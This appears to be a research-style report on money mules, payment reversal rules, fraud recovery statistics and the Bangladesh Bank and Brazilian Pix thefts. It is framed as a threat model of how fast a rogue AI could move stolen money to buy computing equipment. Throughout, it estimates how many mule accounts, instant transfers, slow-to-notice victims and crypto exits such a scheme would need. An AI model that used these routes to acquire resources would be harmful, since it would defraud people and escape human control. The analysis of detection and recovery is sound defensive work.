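Cifas, a British fraud prevention service, counted more than 13,000 money mule cases in the first half of 2026, up 69% on a year earlier (*Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud*, 2026). The account holder was under 30 in 57% of these cases and under 21 in 17%.

The 69% figure overstates recent growth. It implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. The trade news site Biometric Update puts Cifas' total for that year at more than 22,000, which leaves about 14,000 for the second half. Cases have therefore been roughly level for a year. Cifas introduced the category in 2025, so part of the earlier rise probably came from banks starting to use it.

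India has found far more mule accounts. By June 30, 2026, a police registry had given banks details of 3.2 million "Layer 1" accounts, the first stop for stolen money, according to Free Press Journal. Banks had used the registry to decline transactions worth ₹257 billion (about $2.8 billion). News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026) reported a total of 2.7 million accounts in March, so the registry grew by at least 100,000 a month between March and June.

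Researchers know less about the people behind the accounts. *Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK Home Office, surveyed 208 people who were willing to move money for someone else, 99 of whom had already done so. Involvement typically lasted less than a month, and 36% of the reported activities were one-off transfers. In 80% of cases, the request came from someone the mule knew, online or offline. The researchers also interviewed nine former mules, but none had known that the money was criminal, so the study reveals little about people who take part knowingly.

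Some mules stopped after a friend or relative confirmed their suspicions, and others stopped when a bank froze their account. Some lost their bank accounts and got fraud markers on their records, which made it harder to find work or housing, but 30% of the mules in the survey reported no consequences. Few mules go to jail. The European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* describes a 2023 operation in which police from 26 countries identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters but arrested only 1,013 people.

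### How quickly the money leaves

Westmore and Owen (2025), in *Following the Fraud*, studied £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds, a large British bank, over eight weeks in 2024. Of the money the accounts received, 28% left within 15 minutes and another 25% within an hour. Less than 15% remained after 24 hours. Just over half of the outgoing payments were instant transfers. Mules also spent money by debit card and withdrew cash, which takes longer.

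About 60% of the mule accounts were more than a year old, so stricter treatment of new customers wouldn't have caught most of them. The data come from one bank, which also paid for the study, and cover only the mules it had identified.

Given these times, a bank that closes an account the next day saves little of the money that has already passed through and mainly prevents the account from being used again. *RBI Proposes 60-Day Debit Freeze On Suspected Fraud Accounts* (Trivedi, 2026) reports that the Reserve Bank of India wants banks to act immediately on suspicious accounts. Under its September proposal, banks could block payments out of a suspected mule account for up to 60 days and would have to review the case within 20 days.

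### How many accounts $100 million needs

A simple model shows how limits and closures work together. Suppose each account can send an amount *L* per day, and after each day there is a probability *q* that the bank closes it. An account then lasts 1/*q* days on average, so

average amount sent per account = *L* ÷ *q*

If an account could send $10,000 a day and had a 10% chance of being closed each day (both figures are invented), it would last ten days on average and send $100,000. Sending $100 million would then take about 1,000 accounts.

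So the limit on each account still matters to someone with thousands of accounts. If banks halved the limit or doubled the chance of closure, the same $100 million would take 2,000 accounts instead of 1,000.

Moving the money faster takes more accounts. If all 1,000 accounts started on the same day, they would send $10 million that day, $9 million the next, and less each day after that. They would send half the money in about a week and 90% in about three weeks. Sending all of it in one day would take 10,000 accounts, and someone would have to get control of them beforehand. To keep up the first day's pace, the network would need 100 new accounts every day.

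Three Indian police cases from 2026 give a rough check. The Hitavada's *Mule account racket Rs 100 crore trail leads to global online fraud* (2026) describes a network of rented accounts in Nagpur. IANS's *Operation Mule Hunt 2.0* (2026) covers five months of police work across the state of Gujarat. Sharma's *Mumbai Cyber Police Launch Probe Into Suspicious Mule Account* (2026) describes a single account in Nanded that police froze after finding ten days of suspicious activity.

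| Case | Accounts | Money through them | Average per account | Accounts needed for $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagpur | 104 | Over ₹1 billion (about $11 million) | $105,000 | 950 |
| Gujarat | 1,326 | ₹25.6 billion (about $280 million) | $211,000 | 475 |
| Nanded | 1 | ₹2.7 million (about $29,000) | $29,000 | 3,400 |

The invented figure of $100,000 per account is therefore realistic, at least for India. But police may have counted the same money again each time it moved to another account, and their totals may include legitimate payments. In the Nanded case, police had linked only about a third of the money to fraud complaints.

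The evidence on how long accounts survive is weaker. daily.dev's *The Money Mule Solution* summarizes figures from CYBERA, a company that collects information on scammers' accounts. In the second half of 2025, 28% of the mule accounts that CYBERA identified were still active at least 30 days after it first detected them. If every account faced the same daily risk of becoming inactive, that risk would be about 4%. With the $10,000 daily limit, each account would then send about $250,000 on average, and 400 accounts would be enough to send $100 million. CYBERA sells its findings to banks, and its sample may not be typical.

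Under the same model, the $5 million for a room of servers would require only 50 accounts. Human criminals run much larger networks, though not always for much more money. Eurojust (2025), the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, describes a group that recruited hundreds of mules and made an estimated profit of at least €3 million.

### When one account exposes the others

Money moves between the accounts in a network, and the accounts often share phones, addresses or recruiters, so an investigator who finds one can find more. The model leaves this out and treats closing one account as having no effect on the rest.

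In July 2026, a man in Delhi complained that fraudsters offering work from home had cheated him of ₹10,000 (roughly $100). IANS's *Delhi Police bust Rs 70 crore mule account syndicate* (2026) reports that the investigation led police to a network with hundreds of accounts, which they suspect handled more than ₹700 million (about $7.6 million). Police seized 248 bank account kits and 38 SIM cards.

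Suppose that each closure in the 1,000-account network has a 1% chance of exposing the whole network. About 100 accounts close after the first day, so the chance that the network survives to the second day is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%

A network of 1,000 accounts would send about $15 million on average before it collapses, compared with $100 million if closures were independent. A network of 100 accounts is safer because it has fewer closures, and it would send about $6.5 million instead of $10 million. Ten times as many accounts therefore move only a little more than twice as much money. Splitting the accounts into several separate networks would limit the damage from a collapse, but payments toward the same large purchase could connect the networks again.

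The 1% is invented, and real networks can last much longer. Police believe the one in Delhi ran for three or four years. They arrested a bank branch manager and accused people linked to a second bank of helping open accounts without proper identity checks. TaxGuru's *Misuse of Mule Accounts for Diversion of Funds* (2026) reproduces an Indian government answer to parliament about another case, in which police arrested eight bank employees.

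### Looking for networks across banks

A single bank can see money enter and leave a customer's account, but it usually can't follow the money into other banks. With records from many banks, software can treat each account as a point and each payment as a line between two points. It can then look for suspicious patterns, such as one account paying 20 others that all pay the same person a day later, even if no single payment looks unusual.

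The Bank for International Settlements tested this in 2023. *Project Aurora* simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses at 29 financial institutions in six countries, and hid money laundering schemes among the payments. It then compared fixed rules of the kind banks commonly use with four machine learning models. Each method searched one institution's data, then one country's, then all six countries' together.

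The rules found at most 25% of the launderers when applied to one institution at a time. Machine learning models with the same data found more than twice as many. A graph neural network, a model that learns from the connections between accounts, found the most, about 80%, when it had data from all six countries.

Banks often can't legally pool such data, so the researchers repeated the test with encrypted account details and random noise added to the payments. The models still found about 60% of launderers when they used national data and 75% when they used international data. With international data, they also raised 80% fewer false alarms than the rules did.

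The methods would probably do less well on real payments, because the data had no gaps or errors and the simulated launderers kept to the same patterns. A second phase of BIS's *Project Aurora* aims to test the methods in real conditions.

BIS's *Project Hertha*, a later trial with the Bank of England, found a much smaller benefit. It simulated a year of payments among 1.8 million personal accounts in one country, with 2,000 laundering schemes. The banks and the payment system operator used equivalent machine learning models, each flagging the riskiest 1% of accounts.

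| Who looked for illicit accounts | Share found, all schemes | Share found, new kinds of scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, each alone | 44% | 33% |
| Payment system operator alone | 39% | 31% |
| Banks using the operator's findings | 49% | 41% |

The two trials' results differ partly because Hertha's banks already used machine learning. In Aurora, roughly half of the improvement came from replacing the rules with machine learning, which a bank can do without sharing anything. But cooperation in Hertha helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, which is how an AI would have to spread its money. Cooperation doubled accuracy for some of those schemes.

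In the earlier model, $100 million would require about 1,120 accounts instead of 1,000 if the daily chance of closure rose by 12%, as Hertha's overall detection rate did. If the chance of closure tripled, as in Aurora's best case, the same sum would require 3,000 accounts.

Banks are beginning to use such tools on real accounts. Free Press Journal's *AI-Enabled Tool Mule Hunter Detecting 20,000 Mule Accounts Every Month* (2025) reports that nearly 20 banks were using the Indian central bank's MuleHunter.ai in November 2025, and that it was flagging about 20,000 mule accounts a month. In May 2026, the police agreed to feed their registry of suspects into the central bank's system, as The Hitavada's *MoU signed to curb mule accounts* reports. The registry should help, because Hertha's models found 39% of illicit accounts with confirmed cases to learn from and only 6% without them. For payments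 between countries, AMLP Forum reports that Swift and 13 banks doubled real-time detection in a trial with 10 million test transactions.

### What AI changes

In 2010, the security researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley argued that online fraud was limited more by the supply of mules than by that of stolen passwords. AI could ease that shortage. In the 2023 European operation, police found about 23 mules for every recruiter. At that ratio, a 1,000-account network needs about 44 recruiters, whom a criminal has to find, pay and trust. An AI could talk to all the mules itself and track every balance. It would still have to win people's trust, but it could do that online, and Cifas already reports growing concern about criminals using AI to impersonate people.

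AI also helps the banks, which can learn from millions of past payments, whereas an AI moving money would have only its own to learn from. But that AI could change its behavior whenever banks began closing its accounts, and Hertha's banks found only 33% of illicit accounts in new kinds of scheme, compared with 52% in familiar ones.

The account holders don't get any faster. If a payment passes through three people who each take two hours to read a message and send the money on, it takes six hours however fast the AI thinks. Some of them may keep the money. If each had a 5% chance of doing so, about 14% of the money would disappear on the way:

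1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%

A mule who becomes suspicious may also ask a friend for advice or go to the police, which could expose everyone else in a linked network.

An AI could avoid much of this waiting if it controlled the accounts directly. The account kits and SIM cards in Delhi suggest that the operators could use many accounts without asking the holders each time. Software could then pass money on within seconds, though a holder could still have the bank block the account.

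## Whether a payment can be undone

Someone who notices a theft an hour after the money left may get back all of it or none. Each payment type has its own rules about who can reverse a payment and for how long. Most ways of undoing a bank transfer also work only while the recipient's account still holds enough to pay it back.

### Disputes, returns and recalls

Card payments are the easiest to undo. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card can take the money back from the seller's bank, which then takes it from the seller. The seller can contest this, for example with proof of delivery.

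The rules for undoing an ACH payment depend on who started it. If a company pulls money from a consumer's account without permission, the consumer's bank can return the debit up to 60 days later. If the payer sent the money, the payer's bank can reverse mistakes, such as a duplicate payment, but in a fraud it can only ask for the money back. The recipient's bank may refuse or find the account empty.

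Wires are harder to undo. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire, US state laws let the sender cancel it only in a few situations, such as when the order was unauthorized, and generally only if that bank agrees. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to ask their own bank for a recall, as bankers call a request to cancel a wire, and a letter of indemnity, which protects the recipient's bank against losses if it returns money it should have kept. A recall can fail even when the money is still at the recipient's bank, as Bangladesh's central bank found in 2016.

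| Payment type | Who can undo it | Usual time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Card | The cardholder's bank, though the seller can contest it | About 120 days |
| ACH, pulled by the recipient | The payer's bank, if the payer didn't authorize it | 60 days for consumers, two banking days for companies |
| ACH, pushed by the payer | The payer's bank, for certain errors | Five banking days |
| Wire | The recipient's bank, if it agrees to a recall | Mainly how long the money stays in the account |
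| FedNow or RTP | The recipient's bank, if it agrees to a return | Mainly how long the money stays in the account |
| Pix, in Brazil | The recipient's bank, after a fraud claim | 80 days to make the claim |
| Crypto transfer | Nobody but the recipient, though issuers can freeze some tokens, as after the $6.3 billion theft from the exchange Binance in late October 2026 | None |

Police and courts can also have a bank freeze an account. A freeze stops the thief from spending the money, but the victim may need a separate legal process to get it back. In early 2025, a scammer diverted a payment of about $6.7 million that Portland, Oregon, owed to a contractor. *United States Files Forfeiture Action to Recover $6.7 Million in Stolen Funds* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, 2025) reports that the money was still in the receiving account on April 16, when agents seized it under a warrant.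 Prosecutors then had to sue for legal ownership before they could return the money to the city.

The thieves had used an account that was already under suspicion. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), FBI staff had asked for a freeze on the same account in March, after a home buyer in Missouri sent it more than $1.3 million. An AI that reused one account for several thefts would also risk the account already being under suspicion.

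### What the recovery figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) has a team that asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team handled 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, of which banks froze $679 million, or 58%. The FBI calls its domestic figure of 61% a "recovery rate", but like the 58%, it counts frozen money whether or not victims got it back. For transfers abroad, the totals imply a rate of about 52%.

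These cases are a small and favorable sample. IC3 received about a million complaints in 2025, reporting losses of $20.9 billion, and the frozen money was 3.3% of those losses. The FBI has usually wanted cases abroad to involve at least $50,000 and be reported within 72 hours, so the team sees mostly large, recent transfers. More than half of all reported losses involved cryptocurrency, where a request to a bank often can't help.

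The 58% figure therefore roughly describes outcomes when the victim reports a large bank transfer quickly. The 3.3% figure is closer to the outcome for online crime in general, though it leaves out money that banks or police recovered without the team.

Interpol, which links police forces in 196 countries, runs I-GRIP, a system for stopping international payments. In an operation from January to April 2026, 97 countries and territories intercepted $293 million and blocked 31,014 bank accounts, according to Interpol's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026). In one case, Singapore and Oman used I-GRIP to block a transfer of $6.6 million. Interpol doesn't say how much money police failed to stop, so these totals don't give a success rate. In 2024 an Interpol officer told a banking conference that he couldn't yet release statistics on I-GRIP's use, according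 to Finextra's *Sibos*.

Sometimes the victim gets everything back. A Korean steel company sent $3.91 million to a false account in Dubai, then noticed that the shipping documents were forgeries. Police intercepted the money through I-GRIP and returned all of it, according to INTERPOL's *USD 439 million recovered in global financial crime operation*.

### Following the money through Pix

Since 2021, Brazil's central bank has run a mechanism for returning Pix payments. When a customer reports a fraud, the recipient's bank blocks whatever money is in the recipient's account and then reviews the claim. Banco Central do Brasil's October 2025 presentation, *Aprimoramentos no Mecanismo Especial de Devolução*, reports that the mechanism had recovered an average of 9.3% of the disputed money that year.

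The central bank blames the low rate on a rule that let banks block only the first account to receive the money. Thieves quickly moved the money to other accounts. The new version of the mechanism traces payments from one account to the next and sends blocking requests to several banks at once.

The presentation shows how this could work for a victim who loses 1,000 reais. The first account is empty by the time its bank gets the request, so the old mechanism would have recovered nothing. Tracing finds four later payments to accounts used for spreading the money. One account still has 200 reais from the theft, another has nothing and a third has 50. The bank holding the fourth has blocked 800, and the victim needs only 750 of that to recover the full amount.

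The example is constructed, and real thieves may leave less money behind. Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2026) gives May 11, 2026, as the date for extending tracing beyond the first account, so the 9.3% doesn't reflect that change. Banks have up to seven days to review a claim, and the victim's bank then has 72 hours to ask for the money. Correio Braziliense (2026) puts the whole process at up to 11 days, but the thief can't spend the blocked money during the review.

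Brazil has also tried to shorten the time before a claim begins. Since October 2025, banks' apps have had to include a button for disputing a Pix payment, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix 2023-2025* (2026). The mechanism doesn't cover commercial disputes or payments sent to the wrong person by mistake, Itabira Online reports. A buyer therefore couldn't use it just because they disliked what an AI sold them.

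### Repaying the victim

Britain has focused on compensating victims. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers tricked into sending money to fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost. Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running* notes that the rules exclude payments abroad.

In the first year of the rules, victims got back about £173 million, or 88% of the losses covered, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. (APP, or authorized push payment, fraud means that the victim made the payment.) But most of this money may not have been recovered from the thieves. UK Finance complains in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* that the stolen money still goes to organized crime. If a fraudster takes £10,000 and the two banks each pay the victim £5,000, the victim is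 fully repaid but the fraudster still has the £10,000.

The 88% also leaves out many losses. Seers, writing for Reuters, reports that banks returned £354.3 million (61%) of the £576.4 million that customers lost to this type of fraud in 2025. That total includes payments the rules don't cover. The Payment Systems Regulator found that over a third of victims said they hadn't been reimbursed at all, and about half of those had never asked.

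Reimbursement may still reduce theft, because a bank that has to pay half of it has a reason to look for money mules among its own customers. An independent review in July 2026 found that the policy had reduced losses. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) gives the reduction as £73 million. Yet UK Finance's data show that losses from this type of fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Part of the disagreement is about timing, since UK Finance counts a loss when a bank confirms the fraud, which may be years after the payment. UK Finance argues that an analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics undercounts investment and romance scams for this reason.

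The 88% matters very little for an AI trying to buy equipment. The Brazilian and American figures are more relevant because they measure money that a thief could no longer use.

### Detection time and exit time

People who doubt that an AI could use stolen money quickly sometimes argue that banks would simply reverse the payments. This works only if

time to notice + time to freeze < time for the money to get out of reach

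The largest recovery Singapore's police had made by 2024 shows the victim winning. INTERPOL's *Police recover over USD 40 million from international email scam* (2024) gives the dates:

| Date in July 2024 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 19 | A commodity firm sends $42.3 million to a false supplier's account in Timor-Leste |
| Tuesday 23 | The real supplier says it hasn't received payment, and the firm goes to the police |
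| Wednesday 24 | Singapore learns that authorities have intercepted more than $39 million |
| Wednesday 24 to Friday 26 | Police in Timor-Leste arrest suspects and recover another $2 million |

The firm took four days to notice, which would often be too late. But two of those days were a weekend, and $42.3 million is roughly 2% of Timor-Leste's annual economic output. That much money was probably hard to move out of a local account without attracting attention. Delays that hinder a buyer can also give a victim time to recover a payment.

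Arup, a British engineering company, also discovered a fraud too late to recover its money in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and other colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The employee then sent about $25 million in 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud after checking with head office, about a week after the first contact. Later news reports described the money as unrecovered.

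Money can sometimes be recovered after it leaves the first account. In January 2023 a Massachusetts workers' union sent $6.4 million to a fraudster impersonating its investment manager. The money went through several banks, and some of it reached, or was on its way to, a crypto exchange and accounts in Hong Kong, mainland China, Singapore and Nigeria. Investigators still found proceeds in seven US accounts. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Forfeiture of Over $5M of Funds* (2025) reports that the government won ownership of about $5.3 million more than two years after the theft.

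Westmore and Owen's data on mule accounts at Lloyds give a rough idea of how the chance of recovery falls with time:

| Time from the money's arrival to the freeze | Most that the bank could still save |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 72% |
| 1 hour | 47% |
| 24 hours | Less than 15% |

Few victims notice within an hour, so the FBI team's 58% looks surprisingly high beside these figures. But the team's cases are larger, averaging about $300,000, and a mule with a $10,000 daily limit can't move that much in a day. If the money has already gone to another bank, the team can ask that bank to freeze it too.

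An AI could shorten the exit time by preparing accounts in advance and sending every order at once. The FBI already sees thefts with 50 or more simultaneous ACH payments to different accounts. But limits would still hold it back. In the earlier model, an AI would need 50 accounts to move a stolen $5 million, each sending $10,000 a day with a 10% daily chance of closure. After four days, the accounts would have sent

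$500,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³) ≈ $1.7 million

If investigators found all 50 accounts at that point, they could freeze the other $3.3 million. With instant payments and no such limits, the whole sum could be gone before anyone at the victim's company checked the account.

An AI could also choose victims who would take longer to notice. UK Finance reports that victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments on average before they realize they are being scammed, and some scams last for years. There is no victim to report a transaction when an AI earns money honestly, or when it makes a payment within the authority its company gave it, even if it has its own reasons for paying. Reversing payments therefore works well only against a sudden, large theft from a company that checks its accounts daily.

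### Why sellers wait for final funds

Reversals also put the seller at risk. Suppose a company sells $50,000 of servers to a new customer who pays by card, and ships them two days later. If the cardholder disputes the charge after 40 days, the company may lose both the servers and the money. Checks carry a similar risk, because a US bank may have to let a customer spend a deposit before it learns that the check is bad.

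Because card payments can be reversed, sellers of expensive goods often ask strangers to pay by wire, and ship only after their bank confirms that the money has arrived and is final. An AI that really has $50,000 can therefore buy servers faster by wire, even though a card payment takes seconds. Instant payments could shorten the wait further because they become final at any hour.

In the United States, a seller who delivers goods at a fair price, with no reason to suspect the buyer, can generally keep the payment even if the money was stolen. If an AI bought servers this way, investigators would have to try to recover the servers, which may still be in a truck or at a known address. Sellers have less protection if they ignore obvious warning signs, which gives them a reason to ask who is buying.

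## Two thefts through bank payment systems: Bangladesh Bank in 2016 and Brazil in 2025

In February 2016, thieves sent 35 payment orders for about $951 million from an account held by Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They got away with $81 million. In June 2025, other thieves used Pix to take R$541 million (about $97 million) from one Brazilian financial firm in five hours. People carried out both thefts, but the timings give a good idea of how fast an AI could move money if it got into a bank's payment software.

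### Sixteen months of preparation

The U.S. Department of Justice's *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks* (2018) attributes the Bangladesh theft to a North Korean hacking team. The most detailed account is Bangladesh Bank (2019), the central bank's lawsuit against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the money. The lawsuit gives Bangladesh Bank's version, and RCBC denies wrongdoing, but many of the times it lists come from payment messages, RCBC's internal records and a Philippine Senate inquiry.

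According to the lawsuit, the hackers were studying Bangladeshi financial institutions by October 2014. They had chosen Bangladesh Bank by January 2015 and had a hidden way into its network by March. On May 15, 2015, someone opened five US dollar accounts at an RCBC branch in Manila in the names of people who didn't exist and deposited $500 in each. Nobody used the accounts for almost nine months.

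RCBC had a chance to notice when four of the five thank-you letters it had automatically sent to the new customers came back as undeliverable. Its policy required staff to act on returned letters, but nobody did.

### Thursday in New York

The thieves chose a week when the three cities' offices were rarely open together:

| February 2016 | Dhaka | New York | Manila |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday 4 | Open until the evening | Open | Open |
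| Friday 5 | Closed | Open | Open |
| Saturday 6 | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Sunday 7 | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Monday 8 | Open | Open | Closed for Chinese New Year |
| Tuesday 9 | Open | Open | Open |

The hackers logged in to Bangladesh Bank's Swift system at 8:36 p.m. on Thursday in Dhaka (9:36 a.m. in New York). By 11:30 a.m. New York time they had sent 36 orders. The New York Fed rejected 35 of them because they didn't name the correspondent bank that would pass the money on. It was checking for missing details, not fraud. The hackers added the details and resent 34 of the orders. Those 34 and the one order that was complete from the start make up the 35 usually reported.

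Between 12:26 and 1:02 p.m., the New York Fed paid four of the orders, which sent $81 million to RCBC. It also paid $20 million to a recipient in Sri Lanka. The orders came from Bangladesh Bank's system with valid credentials, so authentication couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

The Fed never paid the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million. Fortune (2016), citing an internal Bangladesh Bank document, reports that the Fed had questions about the recipients of some orders, and that it marked the other five for review only after paying them. Reuters reported in 2016 that many of the orders gave the address of RCBC's branch on Jupiter Street, and that a shipping company under US sanctions was also called "Jupiter". This coincidence made the Fed look more closely. A daily limit on the account could have stopped the same payments without relying on luck.

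The order to Sri Lanka named the recipient as the "Shalika Fundation". Staff at Pan Asia Banking Corporation, which received the $20 million, noticed the spelling mistake and the unusual size of the payment, and returned the money. Press reports in 2016 also said Deutsche Bank, the correspondent for this payment, had asked about the name.

### A hold that lasted 45 minutes

The rest of the money reached RCBC on Friday. At 3:13 p.m. in Manila, $22.7 million moved from one of the four accounts to a new account that the branch had opened 13 minutes earlier. Later that afternoon, the branch had to request 20 million pesos (about $400,000) from another branch because it didn't have enough cash for a withdrawal.

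RCBC staff almost stopped the theft. At 5:49 p.m., an operations manager reported the huge payments into inactive accounts, and about an hour later the bank put a hold on them. The branch manager then told senior staff that the account holders were wealthy, long-standing customers, and a senior executive had the hold lifted after about 45 minutes. But the branch was about to close for the long weekend, so $58.2 million stayed in the accounts until Tuesday.

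Bangladesh Bank sent its first stop requests to RCBC at 5:05 p.m. on Monday, almost 90 hours after the first payment left New York. It was a holiday evening in Manila, and RCBC had been logged off Swift since early Sunday. Its staff read the requests at 9:11 a.m. on Tuesday. Bangladesh Bank suspects that someone at RCBC logged off on purpose. Either way, requests sent on Sunday morning would also have waited until Tuesday, unless someone in Dhaka had reached RCBC by phone.

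The requests still arrived in time. When RCBC's staff read them, 72% of the $81 million was in the original accounts. Tuesday's withdrawals began at 10:24 a.m. and ended at 11:37, leaving about $68,000. RCBC froze the accounts at 3:31 p.m. Counting from the first payment, the times were

104 hours to notice + 6 hours to freeze > 106 hours to empty the accounts

so the freeze came about four hours too late.

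The weekend in Dhaka and the holiday in Manila helped the thieves by delaying the alarm, but the branch's closure kept most of the money recoverable for more than three days. If the branch had stayed open, the thieves could probably have emptied the accounts by Friday night.

### Casinos and courts

After the money left the original accounts, a money transfer company changed nearly all of it into pesos. Most of it went to two casinos, and much of the rest left as cash. Philippine money laundering law didn't cover casinos until 2017. At one casino, gamblers played with some of the money for more than a month before the casino seized their remaining chips, worth about $2.3 million. Gambling losses and weeks of delay would make this a poor route for an AI that needed to pay for equipment.

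Bangladesh got back about $15 million from a casino owner, and $66.4 million is still missing, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026). The amount recovered is about 18% of the $81 million. BusinessWorld's *Bangladesh sues RCBC over cyberheist at New York Fed* (2019) reports that a Philippine court sentenced the branch manager to 32 to 56 years in prison for money laundering, and that the Philippine central bank fined RCBC a record 1 billion pesos (about $19 million).

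RCBC itself had returned only $68,000, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). On September 18, 2025, the court in Dhaka ordered the full $81 million confiscated from RCBC. But a court in Bangladesh can't directly take money from a bank in the Philippines, and The New Nation's *BB Reserve Heist* reported that it was unclear when Bangladesh might recover anything.

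The lawsuit in New York also continues. A federal court dismissed it in 2020, and Bangladesh Bank filed again in a state court. In April 2026, the judge in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp*, Masley (2026), granted RCBC's unopposed request to keep some documents sealed. Police in Bangladesh have drafted charges against 64 people, including a former central bank governor, according to the Dhaka newspaper Naya Diganta (2026). The police missed the November 25, 2026 deadline for their investigation report, and the court postponed the deadline for the hundredth time.

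### Five hours on a Monday morning in Brazil

C&M Software connected smaller Brazilian banks and payment firms to the central bank's payment systems. Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Multi-Million Dollar Attack on the Brazilian Financial System* (2025) describes how criminals got in through a C&M employee. Someone approached him in a São Paulo bar in March 2025 and paid him for his login. In May he also helped the criminals get remote access. He confessed to receiving R$15,000 (about $2,700), according to Correio Braziliense (2025). BTW Media's *Pix after hours* reports C&M's position that the thieves misused valid credentials and did not exploit a flaw in its software.

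The thieves also prepared places to send the money. A company created on June 11 later received R$45 million of it, according to LACNIC's *The Perfect Storm* (2025).

The largest known victim was BMP Money Plus, which provides banking services to other financial firms. The thieves took the money from its reserve account at the central bank, which it used to settle payments with other institutions. On June 30, 2025, events went like this:

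| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:03 a.m. | The first stolen payment leaves BMP's reserve account |
| 4:00 a.m. | An employee of another bank phones a BMP executive about an R$18 million payment it has received |
| 5:00 a.m. | BMP contacts C&M |
| 7:04 a.m. | The last stolen payment leaves |

In those five hours the thieves sent 166 Pix payments to 29 companies and 79 people. The payments averaged R$3.3 million (about $580,000), so nine of them would have paid for a $5 million room of servers.

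Pix's settlement system accepted the orders because they carried the right digital signatures and BMP's account held enough money. It doesn't check for fraud, because the sending institution is supposed to have done that already. A bank would normally apply velocity limits, fraud scores and staff reviews before sending an order, and these can stop a thief who has taken over a customer's account. These thieves could send orders as the bank itself, so their orders entered the system after the point where those checks apply.

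BMP learned of the theft after two hours, much sooner than Bangladesh Bank did, but it took another three hours to stop the payments. If the money left at an even pace, about R$210 million had gone by 4 a.m. and R$331 million went afterwards. An emergency switch that let BMP stop payments immediately might have saved more than half the money.

bne IntelliNews' *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm* (2025) reports BMP's statement that the attack also affected five other institutions. Early estimates of the total loss ranged from R$400 million to R$3 billion. Brazil's federal police later put it at about R$813 million (roughly $146 million). BMP said that none of its customers lost money and that it had enough collateral to cover the loss.

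### Buying cryptocurrency with the stolen money

The thieves tried to turn the money into bitcoin and USDT, Tether's dollar stablecoin. SmartPay and Truther, two crypto services run by the same chief executive, noticed unusual purchases at 12:18 a.m., almost two hours before the first payment from BMP. The thieves may therefore have started with another victim. The chief executive said that the services automatically tightened their checks, withheld large sums and began returning them to the institutions involved.

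Some other services let the purchases through. Apura Cyber Intelligence cites a press report that the thieves converted $30 million to $40 million into cryptocurrency, or 21% to 27% of the police's total. The thieves evidently found it easier to move money through Pix than to get it out of the banking system.

By July 3, BMP had recovered about R$160 million, or 30% of its loss. In mid-July, police found the secret key to a crypto wallet during a search and used it to seize R$5.5 million immediately. A court also ordered R$32 million in USDT frozen, and Tether cooperated. Correio Braziliense (2025) reported that a second round of searches in October came with orders to block up to R$640 million in assets, though the authorities may have found much less.

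About half of the money taken from BMP went to one small payment firm, Soffy, in 69 payments. Within a week of the theft, the central bank had suspended Soffy and six other institutions from Pix on suspicion of handling the stolen money. Apura Cyber Intelligence thinks most of the payments went first to smaller institutions with looser identity checks. A thief needs accounts that can receive millions of reais in the middle of the night, and a large bank would be more likely to question such payments.

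### Brazil's new limits

The central bank disconnected C&M on the day of the theft, which disrupted Pix at almost 300 institutions. On July 3 it let C&M resume part of its service, but C&M's clients could use Pix, which normally runs 24 hours a day, only from 6:30 a.m. to 6:30 p.m. on weekdays.

In late August, thieves used another technology provider, Sinqia, to divert about R$710 million, but banks and the central bank blocked much of it. From September 5, 2025, the central bank limited each Pix payment or bank transfer to R$15,000 (about $2,800) at payment institutions that it had not authorized, and at institutions that connected through outside providers such as C&M. Institutions could get the limit lifted by meeting new security requirements. The central bank also gave unauthorized institutions less time to apply for authorization.

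With a limit of R$15,000, taking R$541 million from BMP would have required about 36,000 payments instead of 166. A program could still send that many in five hours, at two per second. But the 108 recipients would have received an average of 334 payments each, which their banks would have noticed much more easily. The limit therefore works best if the receiving banks are also looking for unusual activity. It also inconveniences honest businesses, because a company that owed a supplier R$50,000 might have had to split the payment or use another bank.

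C&M didn't recover from the theft. The central bank now lists it as being in "orderly wind-down", according to BTW Media.

### How the two thefts compare

| | Bangladesh Bank, 2016 | BMP, through C&M, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | About 16 months | At least three months |
| Time to move the money | 36 minutes for the four payments to RCBC; over four days to empty the accounts there | Five hours |
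| Time to detect | 16 hours at RCBC, which lifted its hold; about 90 hours until Bangladesh Bank's first stop request | Two hours, then three more to stop the payments |
| Share stopped | 89% of the $951 million never left New York, and Sri Lanka returned another 2% | Unknown, because nobody has published how much the thieves tried to take |
| Share recovered | About 18% of the $81 million | About 30% within three days |
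| Exit used | Casinos and cash | Small payment firms, then partly cryptocurrency |

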